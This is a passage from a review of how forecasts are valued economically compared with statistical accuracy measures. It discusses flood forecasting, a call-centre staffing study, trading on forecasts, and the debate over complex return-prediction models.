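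A risk-neutral city was better off with the weather ensembles than with no forecasts. A risk-averse city (λ = 0.01) that could spend freely at any lead time would have done better to spend nothing and accept the floods when the damage factor was low. In another version, the city could not spend anything five days ahead, but its spending limit rose as the date approached. With λ at 0.01 and a damage factor above 6, the dressed forecasts were the most valuable in this version, even though they were less accurate at most lead times.

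The river flooded on 36 days in the four years. All three systems predicted floods too often, but the dressed forecasts came closest to the true frequency. The weather ensembles often included a few extremely high flows. A risk-averse city gives those flows a lot of weight, so it spent heavily preparing for floods that didn't happen.

The study shows that the most accurate forecast isn't always the most valuable, but its most risk-averse city is extreme. The paper gives no unit of money for λ. If the unit is the dollar, λ = 0.01 means that 1/λ is 100 dollars, while damage at a factor of 6 can reach 2.25 million dollars. Even if the unit is a thousand dollars, the formula for the grower implies that protection costing a tenth of this damage is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above one in 700 million. Such a city plans for the worst flow in the ensemble, however unlikely. Matte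 and colleagues call their values of λ relatively small, which seems wrong for these stakes. But they do report a real case in which a minister rejected a forecaster's best guess of the peak flow in Prague and demanded the worst case.

Correcting the forecasts could also remove part of the reversal. Even a risk-averse user should be no worse off following calibrated forecasts than having no forecasts, but the simulated city fully trusted forecasts that were not calibrated. Matte and colleagues expect that a statistical correction would raise the forecasts' value, but they did not test this. So the study is better evidence that risk aversion increases the harm from over-forecasting than it is that risk-averse users need less accurate forecasts.

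### Does a risk-neutral user care about sharpness?

A forecast is sharp if its predicted distribution is narrow. In *Economic assessment of flood forecasts for a risk-averse decision-maker*, a conference abstract on the same study, Matte, Boucher and colleagues (2017) claim that a risk-neutral person is by definition indifferent to sharpness and needs only forecasts that agree with observations on average.

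The grower example shows that this claim is wrong. A forecast of a 30% chance of frost every day and a perfect forecast are both right on average, but the perfect forecast is as sharp as possible, and the risk-neutral grower would pay 16.50 euros a day to switch to it. The claim also fails in the paper's own model. If each dollar spent prevents 2 dollars of damage, a risk-neutral city should keep spending until the chance that the damage will exceed what its spending can prevent falls to 50%. The right amount to spend therefore depends on the median of the predicted damage, which can change with the spread even if the average stays the same.

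The claim is true in special cases, such as that of the risk-neutral investor who had no use for a variance forecast. The published article makes the narrower point that a user in the cost-loss model uses only the probability of the event, not the rest of the distribution. That is correct, but sharper forecasts produce more useful probabilities.

In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, Roulston, Bolton and colleagues asked 51 Penn State students to manage a road-salting company for three simulated months. Salting cost 1,000 tokens a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost between 2,000 and 10,000, depending on the day of the week. All the students saw the same temperature forecasts, with the same MSE. One group knew only that the average error was about 2°F. A second group also saw each night's standard error, and a third saw both the standard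 error and the probability of freezing.

The best action after a forecast of 34°F can depend on the forecast's standard error. With normal errors, the chance of a freeze (32°F or below) is about 2% if the standard error is 1°F and 34% if it is 5°F. When the penalty is 10,000 tokens, salting is the better choice on average if the chance of a freeze is above 10%.

Students who saw the standard error had an expected profit of 15,590 tokens a month, against 14,180 for those who did not. Their profit also had a lower variance, 32.0 million against 46.4 million. By the mean-variance shortcut, a manager with 1/λ = 50,000 tokens would value this drop in variance at about 144 tokens, compared with the 1,410-token rise in expected profit. A risk-neutral manager would therefore get most of the benefit too. Adding the probability of freezing made no significant difference.

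Actual profits were the same in the first two groups, about 14,530 tokens. Roulston and colleagues prefer expected profit because it is based on what was known when each decision was made, and they could calculate it exactly because they had generated the temperatures themselves. The benefit was largest in the first month. In that month, a manager who made the best use of the standard error would have acted differently on 6 of the 30 nights from one who salted whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing. In the other two months, they would have differed on only 2 or 3 nights.

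### Risk measures applied to forecast losses

Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, brings risk into the ranking without specifying a user's payoff. The "return" in each period is the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss, usually measured as squared error:

r = L(benchmark) − L(model)

The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. The Sortino ratio divides the average return by a measure of the negative returns only, so it penalises a model for doing worse than the benchmark but not for doing unusually well. Maximum drawdown is the largest cumulative loss relative to the benchmark from a previous peak.

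These measures can separate models with similar average accuracy. In year-ahead forecasts of US unemployment for 2007 to 2019, a random forest reduced the average squared error by 20% and a neural network by 18%, but the random forest's Sortino ratio was 4.8 and the neural network's was 0.5. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, a neural network had a higher average return than the median professional forecaster but a lower Sortino ratio (1.09 against 1.80). Kernel ridge regression, a statistical method for nonlinear relationships, had the highest average return and a Sortino ratio of 2.85. In the M4 forecasting competition, which included 48,000 monthly series, the rankings by average and risk-adjusted performance broadly agreed.

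A risk-averse user may value a model less even though it has a higher Sharpe ratio. Suppose a benchmark misses by 2 on 97% of days and by 10 on the other 3%. Model P misses by 1 on the ordinary days but still by 10 on the bad ones. Model Q misses by 2 every day. Their MSEs are almost the same, 3.97 and 4. P's gains over the benchmark are small and regular, so its Sharpe ratio is 5.7. Q's Sharpe ratio is only 0.18 because its gains are large and rare, even though they come from avoiding the benchmark's worst errors. The user with payoff −e² and λ = 0.05 would still prefer Q, which has a CE of −4 compared with −34.0 for P. The Sortino ratio cannot rank the two models because neither ever does worse than the benchmark.

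The ratios describe the risk of doing worse than the benchmark, which may matter to a central bank that has to justify replacing its current model. Goulet Coulombe connects the Sortino ratio to regret aversion and points out that a long run of poor forecasts may do more harm than the same losses scattered over time. Clustered losses also matter more to a user with exponential utility, which is another reason to look at more than the average.

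If returns are uncorrelated over time, multiplying the Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of periods gives the Diebold-Mariano statistic, a standard statistic for testing whether two models differ in average accuracy. A high Sharpe ratio over many periods is therefore evidence that a model's advantage is not due to chance.

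## The call-centre study: the same models ranked both ways

Bastianin and colleagues ranked the same call-centre models by RMSE and by what a manager would pay for them. Their manager is risk averse, earns a bonus only inside a narrow band, and is usually penalised more for having too few agents than too many. Any of these features could make the two rankings differ. Bastianin and colleagues conclude that the rankings are "quite different", which is fair for the best six or seven models but not for the whole list. Risk aversion accounts for almost none of the difference.

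### The calls and the models

The data are daily counts of calls to the help line of an Italian energy company, whose customers mostly ring about their bills. They cover 749 days from September 2008 to September 2010 and average 31,258 calls a day. Calls fall steadily from Monday to Sunday and peak in winter and summer.

The researchers used the first 371 days to choose and estimate each model, and then forecast the next 28 days. They repeatedly added one day of data, re-estimated the models, and made new forecasts until the end of the series. The comparison in money uses only the next-day forecasts, over 351 days.

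The free benchmark is the seasonal random walk, which repeats the number of calls from the same day of the previous week. The manager could buy any of thirteen other models instead. Most of them forecast the logarithm of the number of calls:

- ARMAX uses the day of the week, the calls one, seven and eight days earlier, and the previous day's forecast error.
- SARMAX is similar, but has a weekly cycle built into its structure and also uses the error from four weeks earlier.
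- ARMAX-GARCH and SARMAX-GARCH add a forecast of how volatile calls will be.
- The Airline model, named after the passenger data it was first used on, starts from last week's change between the same two days and corrects it for recent errors.
- PAR uses the previous two days, with different coefficients for each day of the week.
- TVD-AR lets the weekly pattern shift gradually over time.

The others are Holt-Winters smoothing, three models designed for counts (Poisson, negative binomial and exponential), and two that first remove an estimated pattern from the data (MEM and Spline-SARX). The researchers also built 33 combinations of these models, for a total of 47 forecasts. Only one combination appears in the comparison in money, an average of five models with weights based on how well each fits past data.

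### From a forecast to the manager's pay

The manager puts the forecast into the Erlang-C formula, a standard result from queueing theory, to find the smallest number of agents who can answer 80% of calls within twenty seconds. The study assumes that a call lasts three minutes on average and that the centre is open for 14 hours a day. With n agents and an average of a calls in progress, the share of calls answered in time is

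share = 1 − C × e^(−(n − a) × 20/180)

where C is the probability that a caller has to wait at all, which also depends on n and a. The 20 and 180 are the target wait and the length of a call in seconds.

If an average day's 31,258 calls arrive evenly, a is 31,258 × 3 / (14 × 60), or about 112. The centre answers about 78% of calls in time with 118 agents and 83% with 119, so it needs 119.

After each day, the company runs the same formula on the actual number of calls to get the ideal number of agents, and compares it with the number the manager scheduled. The manager receives a fixed 43 euros a day, plus or minus an amount that depends on the ratio of scheduled to ideal staff. The last column of the table shows what the bands mean on a day that needs 119 agents.

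| Scheduled staff as a share of ideal | Bonus or penalty (euros) | Agents, if 119 are ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | −10 | 95 or fewer |
| 80–90% | −5 | 96–107 |
| 90–95% | −2.50 | 108–113 |
| 95–105% | +10 | 114–124 |
| 105–110% | −1.25 | 125–130 |
| 110–120% | −2.50 | 131–142 |
| 120% or more | −10 | 143 or more |

The researchers estimate the probability of each band from the share of days on which a model fell in that band, and treat the days as independent. They then calculate δ for each model from the manager's total pay over the 351 days, using exponential utility.

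The researchers invented this pay scheme. They justify the heavier penalties for understaffing by noting that many call centres have contracts that fine them when callers wait too long. But no real manager worked under these terms, so the size of δ depends partly on the researchers' choices. If they had doubled every bonus and penalty, δ would have roughly doubled. The order of the models is more informative than the size of δ.

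### The two rankings

The table shows the results for the lowest level of risk aversion. It gives RMSE as a percentage of the benchmark's, so lower is better. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Model | RMSE | δ (euros) | Place by RMSE | Place by δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 55.86 | 1,517 | 1 | 4 |
| SARMAX-GARCH | 56.85 | 1,687 | 2= | 1= |
| Combination | 56.85 | 1,687 | 2= | 1= |
| SARMAX | 57.06 | 1,414 | 4 | 6 |
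| ARMAX | 58.40 | 1,377 | 5 | 7 |
| ARMAX-GARCH | 58.50 | 1,545 | 6 | 3 |
| PAR | 59.02 | 1,434 | 7 | 5 |
| Holt-Winters | 61.19 | 1,218 | 8 | 9 |
| TVD-AR | 62.27 | 1,342 | 9 | 8 |
| Spline-SARX | 62.72 | 1,031 | 10 | 10 |
| Negative binomial | 76.10 | 989 | 11= | 11= |
| Exponential | 76.10 | 989 | 11= | 11= |
| Poisson | 76.36 | 912 | 13 | 13 |
| MEM | 123.66 | −933 | 14 | 14 |

The Airline model has the lowest RMSE but ranks fourth by δ. SARMAX-GARCH has an MSE 3.6% higher than the Airline model's, yet the manager would pay 170 euros more for it. ARMAX-GARCH rises from sixth by RMSE to third by δ. The study also reports ΔV, which necessarily gives the same order as δ.

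The models with and without GARCH make the clearest comparison. Adding GARCH to ARMAX leaves the RMSE almost unchanged (58.50 against 58.40) but raises δ by about 168 euros. Adding it to SARMAX lowers the RMSE by only 0.21 but raises δ by about 274 euros. A manager who looked only at the RMSE would probably think GARCH made no difference.

The combination matches SARMAX-GARCH to the last printed digit in every column. Its weights depend exponentially on differences in fit, so a model that fits even slightly better than the rest can receive nearly all the weight, as SARMAX-GARCH appears to have done. Bastianin and colleagues recommend SARMAX-GARCH because it is as valuable as the combination and cheaper to maintain. That is sensible advice, but the two probably tie because they are effectively the same model.

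### How different are the rankings?

The two rankings have a Spearman rank correlation of 0.92 over all 14 rows of Bastianin and colleagues' table, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. This figure is calculated from the table, as Bastianin and colleagues do not calculate a correlation themselves. Without the duplicate combination, the 13 models form 78 pairs, and the two rankings order only seven of those pairs differently.

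Most of this agreement comes from the weaker models. The count models and MEM are so much less accurate than the rest that they would rank last on almost any measure. The same seven forecasts take the top seven places in both rankings, but among those seven the correlation is only 0.42. Without the combination, the correlation falls to 0.26, and the two rankings order six of the fifteen pairs of remaining forecasts differently.

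The study's list of main results includes the finding that the economic and statistical evaluations "deliver consistent results", which seems to contradict its later remark that the rankings are quite different. Both statements are defensible, because RMSE is a good guide to which models to discard but doesn't help much in choosing among the rest. The cost of relying on it is modest here. A manager who picked the Airline model for its RMSE would get 90% of the value of the best model, losing about 48 cents a day.

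### Could the difference be chance?

The researchers tested whether chance could explain the statistical rankings, but they did not test the ranking by δ. One of their tests, the model confidence set, starts with all 47 forecasts and checks whether chance could explain the differences in their average losses. If not, it drops the worst forecast and repeats the check until it can no longer rule out chance. For next-day forecasts under squared error, four individual models remain at the 90% confidence level: SARMAX, SARMAX-GARCH, PAR and Airline. The test therefore cannot distinguish Airline from SARMAX-GARCH by MSE, and Airline's first place may be due to chance.

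The test eliminates ARMAX-GARCH, although it has the third-highest δ, and keeps PAR, despite its higher RMSE. This can happen because the test measures the average difference in loss relative to how much that difference varies from day to day.

The study gives no standard error for δ. The 170-euro gap between SARMAX-GARCH and Airline is small. Moving one day from the mildest understaffing penalty to the bonus is worth 12.50 euros, so about 14 such days out of 351 would account for the gap.

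By a rough calculation, luck could explain some of the gap between SARMAX-GARCH and Airline. Suppose the two models led to different pay on one day in five, always by 12.50 euros. SARMAX-GARCH would then have done better on about 42 of those 70 days and Airline on about 28. If the days are independent, the standard error of the total difference is about 105 euros, and the gap is only 1.6 standard errors. If the models differed on just one day in ten, the standard error would be about 74 euros and the gap would look more convincing. The true standard error depends on the daily results, which the study does not report. Chance could easily produce smaller gaps, such as the 20 euros between PAR and SARMAX.

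The researchers also used the same 351 days to choose SARMAX-GARCH as the best of thirteen models and to value it. A model that ranks first in such a comparison is likely to have done so partly by luck, so its δ probably overstates what it would have earned afterwards. They could have checked this by applying the confidence-set procedure to daily pay instead of squared errors.

### Risk aversion makes almost no difference

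The most the manager would pay for SARMAX-GARCH is 1,687.40 euros at the lowest level of risk aversion and 1,687.20 at the highest. No model's δ changes by more than 54 cents, and the ranking stays the same.

The pay scheme explains why. Daily pay varies most if the manager gets the full bonus on half the days and the full penalty on the other half, which gives a variance of 100. If the days are independent, the variance of the total is then at most 351 × 100 = 35,100. By the mean-variance shortcut, the risk premium at λ = 0.0005 is at most

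(0.0005 / 2) × 35,100 ≈ 8.8 euros

Two models' risk premiums can therefore differ by at most about 9 euros, far less than the 170-euro gap at the top.

The actual effect is even smaller. Every bonus and penalty is a multiple of 1.25 euros, so the difference in total pay between two models is too. Every δ in the table above is within 30 cents of such a multiple. For SARMAX-GARCH, the nearest multiple is 1,687.50 euros, 10 cents above its δ. So δ is almost exactly the extra pay the manager would have received, and a risk-neutral manager would have ranked the models in the same order.

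A model's errors may not be independent from day to day, since a model that misjudges a seasonal change can be wrong for weeks. But to close the 170-euro gap at the highest level of risk aversion, the variance of pay would have to be about 750,000 higher under SARMAX-GARCH than under Airline, which is more than twenty times the largest total variance possible with independent days. Errors are unlikely to cluster that severely, although clustering could reorder models that are only a few euros apart.

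### Steps, unequal penalties and busy days

The remaining factor is the shape of the pay scheme, in which the manager's pay changes most sharply at the edge of the bonus band. On a day that needs 119 agents, scheduling 113 instead of 114 costs the manager 12.50 euros. When the centre is overstaffed, going from 125 agents to 142 costs only another 1.25 euros.

Suppose one model schedules 7 agents too many on each of ten such days. Its mean squared error in agents is 49, and the manager loses 12.50 euros in penalties. Another model is exactly right on eight days and 17 agents too high on two. Its mean squared error is higher, at 57.8, but the manager gains 75 euros. The scheme rewards models that are often very close and penalises occasional large errors only lightly. The best forecast for this manager is therefore near the most likely number of calls, which may differ from the mean, the forecast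 that minimises expected squared error.

Shortages of up to 20% are also penalised more than equally large surpluses, but by at most 2.50 euros. Compared with earning the bonus, being 5–10% short costs the manager 12.50 euros, and being 5–10% over costs 11.25. At 10–20% the costs are 15 and 12.50 euros, and beyond 20% they are equal. Producing the 170-euro gap by turning shortages into equally large surpluses would therefore take at least 68 days, compared with 14 days moved into the bonus band.

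This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the steps matter more than the asymmetry. Bastianin and colleagues also ranked the models by quad-quad loss, which has no steps and weights under-forecasts about 1.4 times as heavily as over-forecasts. SARMAX-GARCH was then the best individual model for next-day forecasts, so unequal weights alone can put it ahead of Airline. However, those weights are more unequal than the pay scheme's, and Airline remained in the confidence set.

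The pay scheme also measures errors in percentages, while the MSE measures them in calls, a difference the study does not discuss. A 5% error is 3,000 calls on a day with 60,000 calls and 500 on a day with 10,000. The larger error adds 36 times as much to the MSE but has about the same effect on the manager's pay. A model that does well on busy Mondays will have a low RMSE even if it does badly on quiet Sundays, although both days count equally towards the manager's pay. Some of the reordering may come from this difference alone, rather than from steps or unequal penalties.

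Three further calculations would separate these explanations:

1. Keep the bands but replace each pair of penalties with its average, so that shortages and surpluses cost the same. If SARMAX-GARCH still leads, unequal penalties are not needed to explain its position.
2. Keep the unequal penalties but let them rise smoothly with the size of the error. If Airline then moves up to first place, the steps were responsible.
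3. Rank the models by squared percentage error. If this gives the same order as δ, the weight that the MSE puts on busy days is enough to explain the difference.

All three need only the daily forecasts and calls, but the researchers are not allowed to release the company's data.

A manager might also do better by scheduling a fixed percentage more or fewer agents than the formula gives, which the study does not test. If Airline's forecasts were slightly too low on many days, adding a small margin based on its past errors could close the gap, since that would take only 14 more days in the bonus band.

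### What GARCH contributes

Bastianin and colleagues conclude that call centres should invest in models that predict volatility as well as the expected number of calls, because greater uncertainty requires more staff. But the decision rule for the manager in their study uses only the point forecast, so two models with the same point forecast lead to the same staffing and the same pay, even if their volatility forecasts differ.

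GARCH can raise δ here only by changing the point forecasts. One way it could do so is through estimation, which gives less weight to days with high estimated variance, so the model's other coefficients may fit ordinary days more closely. That would put more days in the bonus band without necessarily lowering the RMSE, which fits the pattern in the table. Without a count of days in each band, this explanation is a guess.

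The forecasts of the whole distribution do not show a broader advantage for GARCH. For the Italian data, the researchers scored these forecasts with the same measure that Wang and colleagues used for inventories. Lower scores are better, and SARMAX scored 3,941 while SARMAX-GARCH scored 4,009. ARMAX also did slightly better without GARCH. A manager who set a staffing margin from the predicted distribution might still have found GARCH useful, but the researchers did not test that decision rule.

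### Value to the manager and value to the company

The δ figures measure what a model is worth to the manager, not to the company. SARMAX-GARCH is worth about 4.80 euros a day to the manager. If agents cost 10 euros an hour, one unnecessary agent costs the company 140 euros over a 14-hour day. The company would probably pay far more than the manager for a better forecast, and might rank the models differently.

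*Optimal call center forecasting and staffing* derives a ranking from the centre's costs instead. In its model, the centre schedules agents in advance and corrects the number at extra cost once it knows more about the day's calls. Staffing errors are then roughly proportional to forecast errors, so the best measure of a forecast is a weighted sum of its absolute errors. The centre should initially staff to a quantile of predicted demand. These costs rise steadily with the size of the error and have no bonus band. If they describe real centres better, the steps that seem to drive the ranking by δ come from the manager's contract. A company using such a contract would then be paying its manager to choose a model that might not minimise the company's costs.

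### An inconsistency in the risk aversion figures

The study sets 1/λ at 10%, 50% and 70% of the range of possible bonus pay, and its text gives these amounts as 732, 3,660 and 5,124 euros. They correspond to λ values of about 0.0014, 0.0003 and 0.0002, but the columns in the results table are for 0.0005, 0.0003 and 0.0002.

The table contains enough information to recover the values actually used. For any two models, the ratio of their ΔVs depends only on λ and their δs:

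ΔV₁ / ΔV₂ = (1 − e^(−λδ₁)) / (1 − e^(−λδ₂))

With SARMAX-GARCH and MEM, this gives 1/λ of about 6,588, 3,660 and 2,196 euros. These are 90%, 50% and 30% of 7,320 euros, and they match the column headings after rounding. The 7,320 figure is slightly too high, since it corresponds to 20 euros a day for 366 days instead of 351.

The manager in the table is therefore less risk averse than the most cautious one described in the text. This hardly affects the conclusions, because even with 1/λ at 732 euros, the risk premium could be at most 24 euros if the days are independent.

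The ΔV figures also imply a certainty equivalent for the benchmark. It should be almost the same in all three columns, but it comes out at about 14,680, 14,430 and 14,460 euros, so some other input must also differ from the description. All three are below the manager's fixed pay of 15,093 euros, which means that penalties outweighed bonuses with the benchmark. With SARMAX-GARCH, the manager would have earned roughly 1,000 to 1,300 euros more than the fixed pay, out of a possible 3,510.

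### Robustness checks and later work

The researchers repeated the statistical ranking with a rolling window, estimating each model on only the most recent 371 days. For next-day forecasts, Airline fell from first to sixth by MSE among the individual models, while SARMAX came first and SARMAX-GARCH second. The study's most striking reversal, between Airline and SARMAX-GARCH, therefore depends partly on how much past data the models use. The researchers did not recalculate δ with the rolling window, so it is unclear whether the two rankings would have agreed more overall.

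The forecast horizon matters too. In the main analysis, SARMAX-GARCH had the lowest MSE of the individual models for forecasts 7 and 28 days ahead. For a manager who scheduled staff a week ahead, the same model might have been best by both MSE and δ, but the study gives δ only for next-day forecasts.

They also tested the models on calls to two banks, one in Israel with about 1,000 calls a day and one in the United States with about 45,000. GARCH models had the lowest MSE in most comparisons. The paper says they had the lowest MSE in every country and at every horizon, but its table shows two exceptions: Airline for the next day in Italy, and TVD-AR for 28 days ahead in the United States. The paper doesn't rank the models by δ for either bank, so the evidence that value and MSE disagree comes from one call centre.

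In another check, the researchers corrected a known bias in models of log calls. Converting a forecast of the logarithm back into calls gives roughly the median, which is lower than the mean when the distribution has a long upper tail. Raising the forecasts to correct for this lowered the RMSE in all eight comparisons for the two banks but raised it by 3 to 5% in all four for Italy. Higher forecasts mean fewer shortages, so the check would have been a natural test of the pay scheme, but they report only the RMSE.

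Bastianin, Galeotti and Manera (2011), in *Forecast evaluation in call centers*, had already used certainty equivalents and the value of information for this purpose. The monetary results are the same in the 2016 and 2018 working papers, but a table changed. The 2016 version listed SARMAX-GARCH as the model with the lowest next-day MSE in Italy, which contradicted the RMSE figures in the same paper. The 2018 version lists Airline instead. Bastianin and colleagues published the article in *Empirical Economics* in 2019.

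Few researchers seem to have adopted the method. The University of Milan's catalogue lists one Scopus citation for the article by Bastianin and colleagues, and every work citing the 2011 paper in the economics index IDEAS is a version of the same study. A replication with a real manager's contract, or a centre's actual wages and penalties, would be more informative than further tests on the same 351 days.

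## Trading on forecasts: profits and error measures compared

The call-centre researchers had to invent a pay scheme to give their forecasts a monetary value. In financial markets, researchers can use past prices to calculate what any trade would have earned. They have compared forecasters' trading profits with their squared errors since at least the 1980s, and most have found only a weak relationship. But profits vary much more than errors do, and many of the samples are small.

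### Interest rates and the direction of change

Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why profit-maximising firms pay for professional forecasts when a naive model often does about as well by RMSE or average absolute error. They suggested that these measures may have little to do with the profits a forecast brings.

One test used forecasts of the interest rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. According to Dorfman and McIntosh, profits from trading on the forecasts had no significant correlation with root mean squared error (RMSE). The correlation was often positive, meaning that forecasts with larger errors tended to earn more. Profits did correlate significantly with directional accuracy, the share of forecasts that correctly predict whether the rate will rise or fall.

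The trading rule explains much of this. One of Leitch and Tanner's rules resembled the buy-or-sell rule in Dorfman and McIntosh's simulations. The size of the predicted change does not affect the trade, so applying the rule is another threshold decision, with the threshold at the current price.

Suppose a rate rises by 20 hundredths of a point, falls by 10, rises by 15 and falls by 25 over four months. A naive forecast of no change has an RMSE of 18 and never leads to a trade. A professional forecasts a rise of 50, a fall of 45, a rise of 50 and a fall of 60. The professional's RMSE is 34, almost twice as high, but a trader who follows these forecasts gains on every move, for a total of 70. At 25 dollars per hundredth of a point, that is 1,750 dollars before trading costs.

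Directional accuracy is also an imperfect guide to profit, because some moves are larger than others. A forecaster who is right about the first three months and wrong about the fourth gains 45 and loses 25. One who is right only about the two largest moves also gains 45 and loses 25, and so earns the same profit despite being right 50% of the time instead of 75%.

Leitch and Tanner add that if their results hold generally, least-squares regression may be the wrong tool for many studies of economic behaviour. It sets a model's coefficients to minimise squared errors, which is not what a profit-seeking firm would want from the model. Dorfman and McIntosh cite two other studies, by Figlewski and Urich and by Hein and Spudeck, that also found profits unrelated to the size of forecast errors.

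A weak correlation is less surprising when the forecasts are about equally accurate. In the call-centre study, most of the agreement between RMSE and value came from a few very poor models. If professional forecasters are all about as accurate as a naive model, the differences in their RMSE may be mostly due to chance, in which case they cannot predict profits.

### Choosing among hog-price forecasters

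Dorfman and McIntosh asked which measure of past performance a trader should use to choose a forecaster. Their simulated trader received quarterly hog price forecasts from a structural economic model, a time-series model and experts at the University of Missouri's extension service. Each quarter from 1977 to 1992, the trader picked the forecaster with the best results over the previous four quarters and bought or sold one contract for 40,000 pounds of hogs based on its forecast.

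Over the 64 quarters, a trader who picked the forecaster with the lowest recent MSE earned an average of 341 dollars a quarter, while one who picked the forecaster with the highest recent profit earned 669 dollars. The table gives the results of choosing by certainty equivalent (CE) and by V, the rescaled expected utility. The last column gives the cost of risk under the mean-variance approximation, (λ/2) × variance, for profits with a standard deviation of 2,000 dollars.

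| λ | Average profit, choosing by CE (dollars) | Average profit, choosing by V | Cost of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 802 | 670 | 20,000 |
| 0.003 | 911 | 860 | 6,000 |
| 0.001 | 755 | 743 | 2,000 |
| 0.0005 | 755 | 755 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 669 | 669 | 200 |

The evidence is weaker than Dorfman and McIntosh suggest when they conclude that CE is the best measure for choosing a forecaster and that MSE is "far inferior". Quarterly profits had standard deviations of 2,000 to 2,200 dollars, so each average has a standard error of about 260 dollars. The largest gap, between 911 and 341 dollars, is about 1.5 times its standard error if the two traders' profits are independent. If the profits have a correlation of 0.5 because the traders often follow the same forecaster, the gap is about 2.2 times its standard error. But 911 dollars is also the best result from eight values of λ. Choosing by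 past profit does not depend on λ, and its lead of 328 dollars over MSE is only about one standard error.

Wherever choosing by CE earned more than choosing by past profit, the cost of risk was higher than the average profit. At λ = 0.0005, for example, the trader earned 755 dollars a quarter, but the cost of risk was 1,000 dollars, so they would have preferred not to trade. Dorfman and McIntosh overlook this because they compare the methods by average profit instead of by the trader's own CE.

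At λ = 0.0001, trading is worthwhile, and choosing a model by CE or by past profit leads to the same result. This trader would pay about 328 dollars a quarter to stop choosing by MSE, if the difference is not due to chance.

At λ = 0.001, the unexplained gap between choosing by CE and choosing by V totals only 750 dollars over 64 quarters, an amount that a single different trade could produce. At λ = 0.01, the gap totals about 8,400 dollars.

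The experiment also tests a narrower claim than its conclusion, because the trader ranks the forecasters on only four quarterly errors. With so short a record, a forecaster may have had the lowest MSE in the past year by luck. The result might have been different if the trader had ranked the forecasters over ten years.

### Stock returns

Researchers who forecast stock returns usually compare a model with the historical average return. They report an out-of-sample R²:

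R² = 1 − MSE(model) / MSE(historical average)

"Out of sample" means that each forecast uses only earlier data. A negative R² means that the model's squared errors were larger than those of the historical average.

Cenesizoglu and Timmermann (2012), in *Do return prediction models add economic value?*, compared a large set of models by mean squared error (MSE) and by economic value to an investor. Many models had a higher MSE than one that assumes a constant average return, yet improved the investor's portfolio. Across models, accuracy and economic value were generally positively correlated, but only weakly. Some of the mismatch may come from the models' volatility forecasts, which do not affect the MSE.

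A model can also have a negative R² because its forecasts are too large. Suppose the market's expected monthly return above that of a safe asset is +0.5% in half of all months and −0.5% in the other half. The unpredictable part of the return has a standard deviation of 5%, and the historical average is zero. One model forecasts the expected return exactly. A second model always gets the sign of the expected return right but forecasts +2% or −2%.

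| Forecast | MSE | R² | Annual Sharpe ratio of trading on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 25.25 | 0 | no trades |
| ±0.5% | 25.00 | 1.0% | 0.35 |
| ±2% | 27.25 | −7.9% | 0.35 |

An investor who always trades the same amount, buying before a predicted rise and selling before a predicted fall, earns the same with either model. An investor who takes the forecasts at face value does better with the first. With λ = 4 and payoffs measured as a share of wealth, the best holding is the forecast return divided by 4 × 0.0025. This investor puts 50% of wealth into the market with the first model, for a CE of 0.125% a month. With the second they put in 200%, for a CE of −1% a month, which is worse than having no model. A negative R² therefore matters to an investor who acts on the forecasts as they are, but not necessarily to one who can rescale them.

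In *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, Guo and Wachter (2026) apply a similar idea to 46 published predictors of US stock returns, slightly more than half of which have a negative out-of-sample R². They build a portfolio for each predictor without forecasting the size of the return. They hold the market in proportion to how far the predictor is from its past average, reverse the direction if the strategy has lost money so far, and scale the position to a fixed level of risk. The portfolios had significantly positive alphas on average, where alpha is the return beyond what a portfolio's exposure to the market explains.

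Their explanation is that estimating a coefficient is costly. In a simple regression on t months of data, error in the estimated slope adds about 1/t of the return's variance to the MSE. So

expected out-of-sample R² ≈ true R² − 1/t

With 500 months of data, the penalty is 0.20%. Guo and Wachter estimate that the predictors' true R² is about 0.14%, so the expected out-of-sample R² is −0.06%, even though the predictors work. A true R² of 0.14% a month corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of roughly 0.13 for a strategy that follows the predictor. The portfolios depend only on the sign of the slope, which is easier to estimate than its size.

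Guo and Wachter conclude that the predictors have been successful historically. An investor choosing a model today should be more cautious, because the alphas became statistically insignificant after researchers published the predictors. Guo and Wachter think investors eliminated the gains by trading on the predictors.

### The dispute over complex models

The most prominent claim that MSE mismeasures value in finance comes from Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They forecast the US market's monthly return with up to about 12,000 parameters, sometimes estimated from only 12 months of data. They created thousands of "random features" from 15 standard predictors, such as lagged returns. Each feature is a sine or cosine of a random mix of the predictors. A regression with more parameters than months can fit past returns exactly in infinitely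 many ways. Their "ridgeless" version uses the exact fit with the smallest coefficients, while ridge regression shrinks the coefficients further.

From 1926 to 2020, trading on the forecasts raised the annual Sharpe ratio by about 0.47 over holding the market, with a t-statistic near 3. Yet the vast majority of the models had a substantially negative R². Kelly and colleagues argue that R² is the wrong measure of economic benefit because it depends heavily on how much the forecasts vary, as with the ±2% forecasts. They prove that, under their assumptions, out-of-sample performance improves as a model becomes more complex. Their strategies also reduced stock holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period.

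Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy made money but does not accept that the model learned how to do so. When a regression has more parameters than months, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the estimation period. The weights depend on how similar each past month's predictors are to the current ones. For Kelly and colleagues' features, the similarity of two months is roughly exp(−2 × distance²), where distance is the distance between their predictors. Similarity falls from 0.92 at a distance of 0.2 to 0.14 at a distance of 1.

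Most of the predictors change slowly, so the most recent months are usually the most similar to the present, and the forecast is high when recent returns have been high. This amounts to a momentum strategy, which buys after prices have risen. When the predictors become volatile, past months are less similar, all the weights shrink, and the strategy holds less stock. Volatility tends to rise before recessions, which would explain why the strategy sold before them.

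Nagel's most convincing test used artificial data. He altered the market's returns so that rises tended to precede falls. A model that learned from its data should have started to sell after rises, but the complex model still bought and lost money. In another test, Nagel removed most of the predictors' information about returns but kept their persistence and volatility. The strategy earned almost the same abnormal returns.

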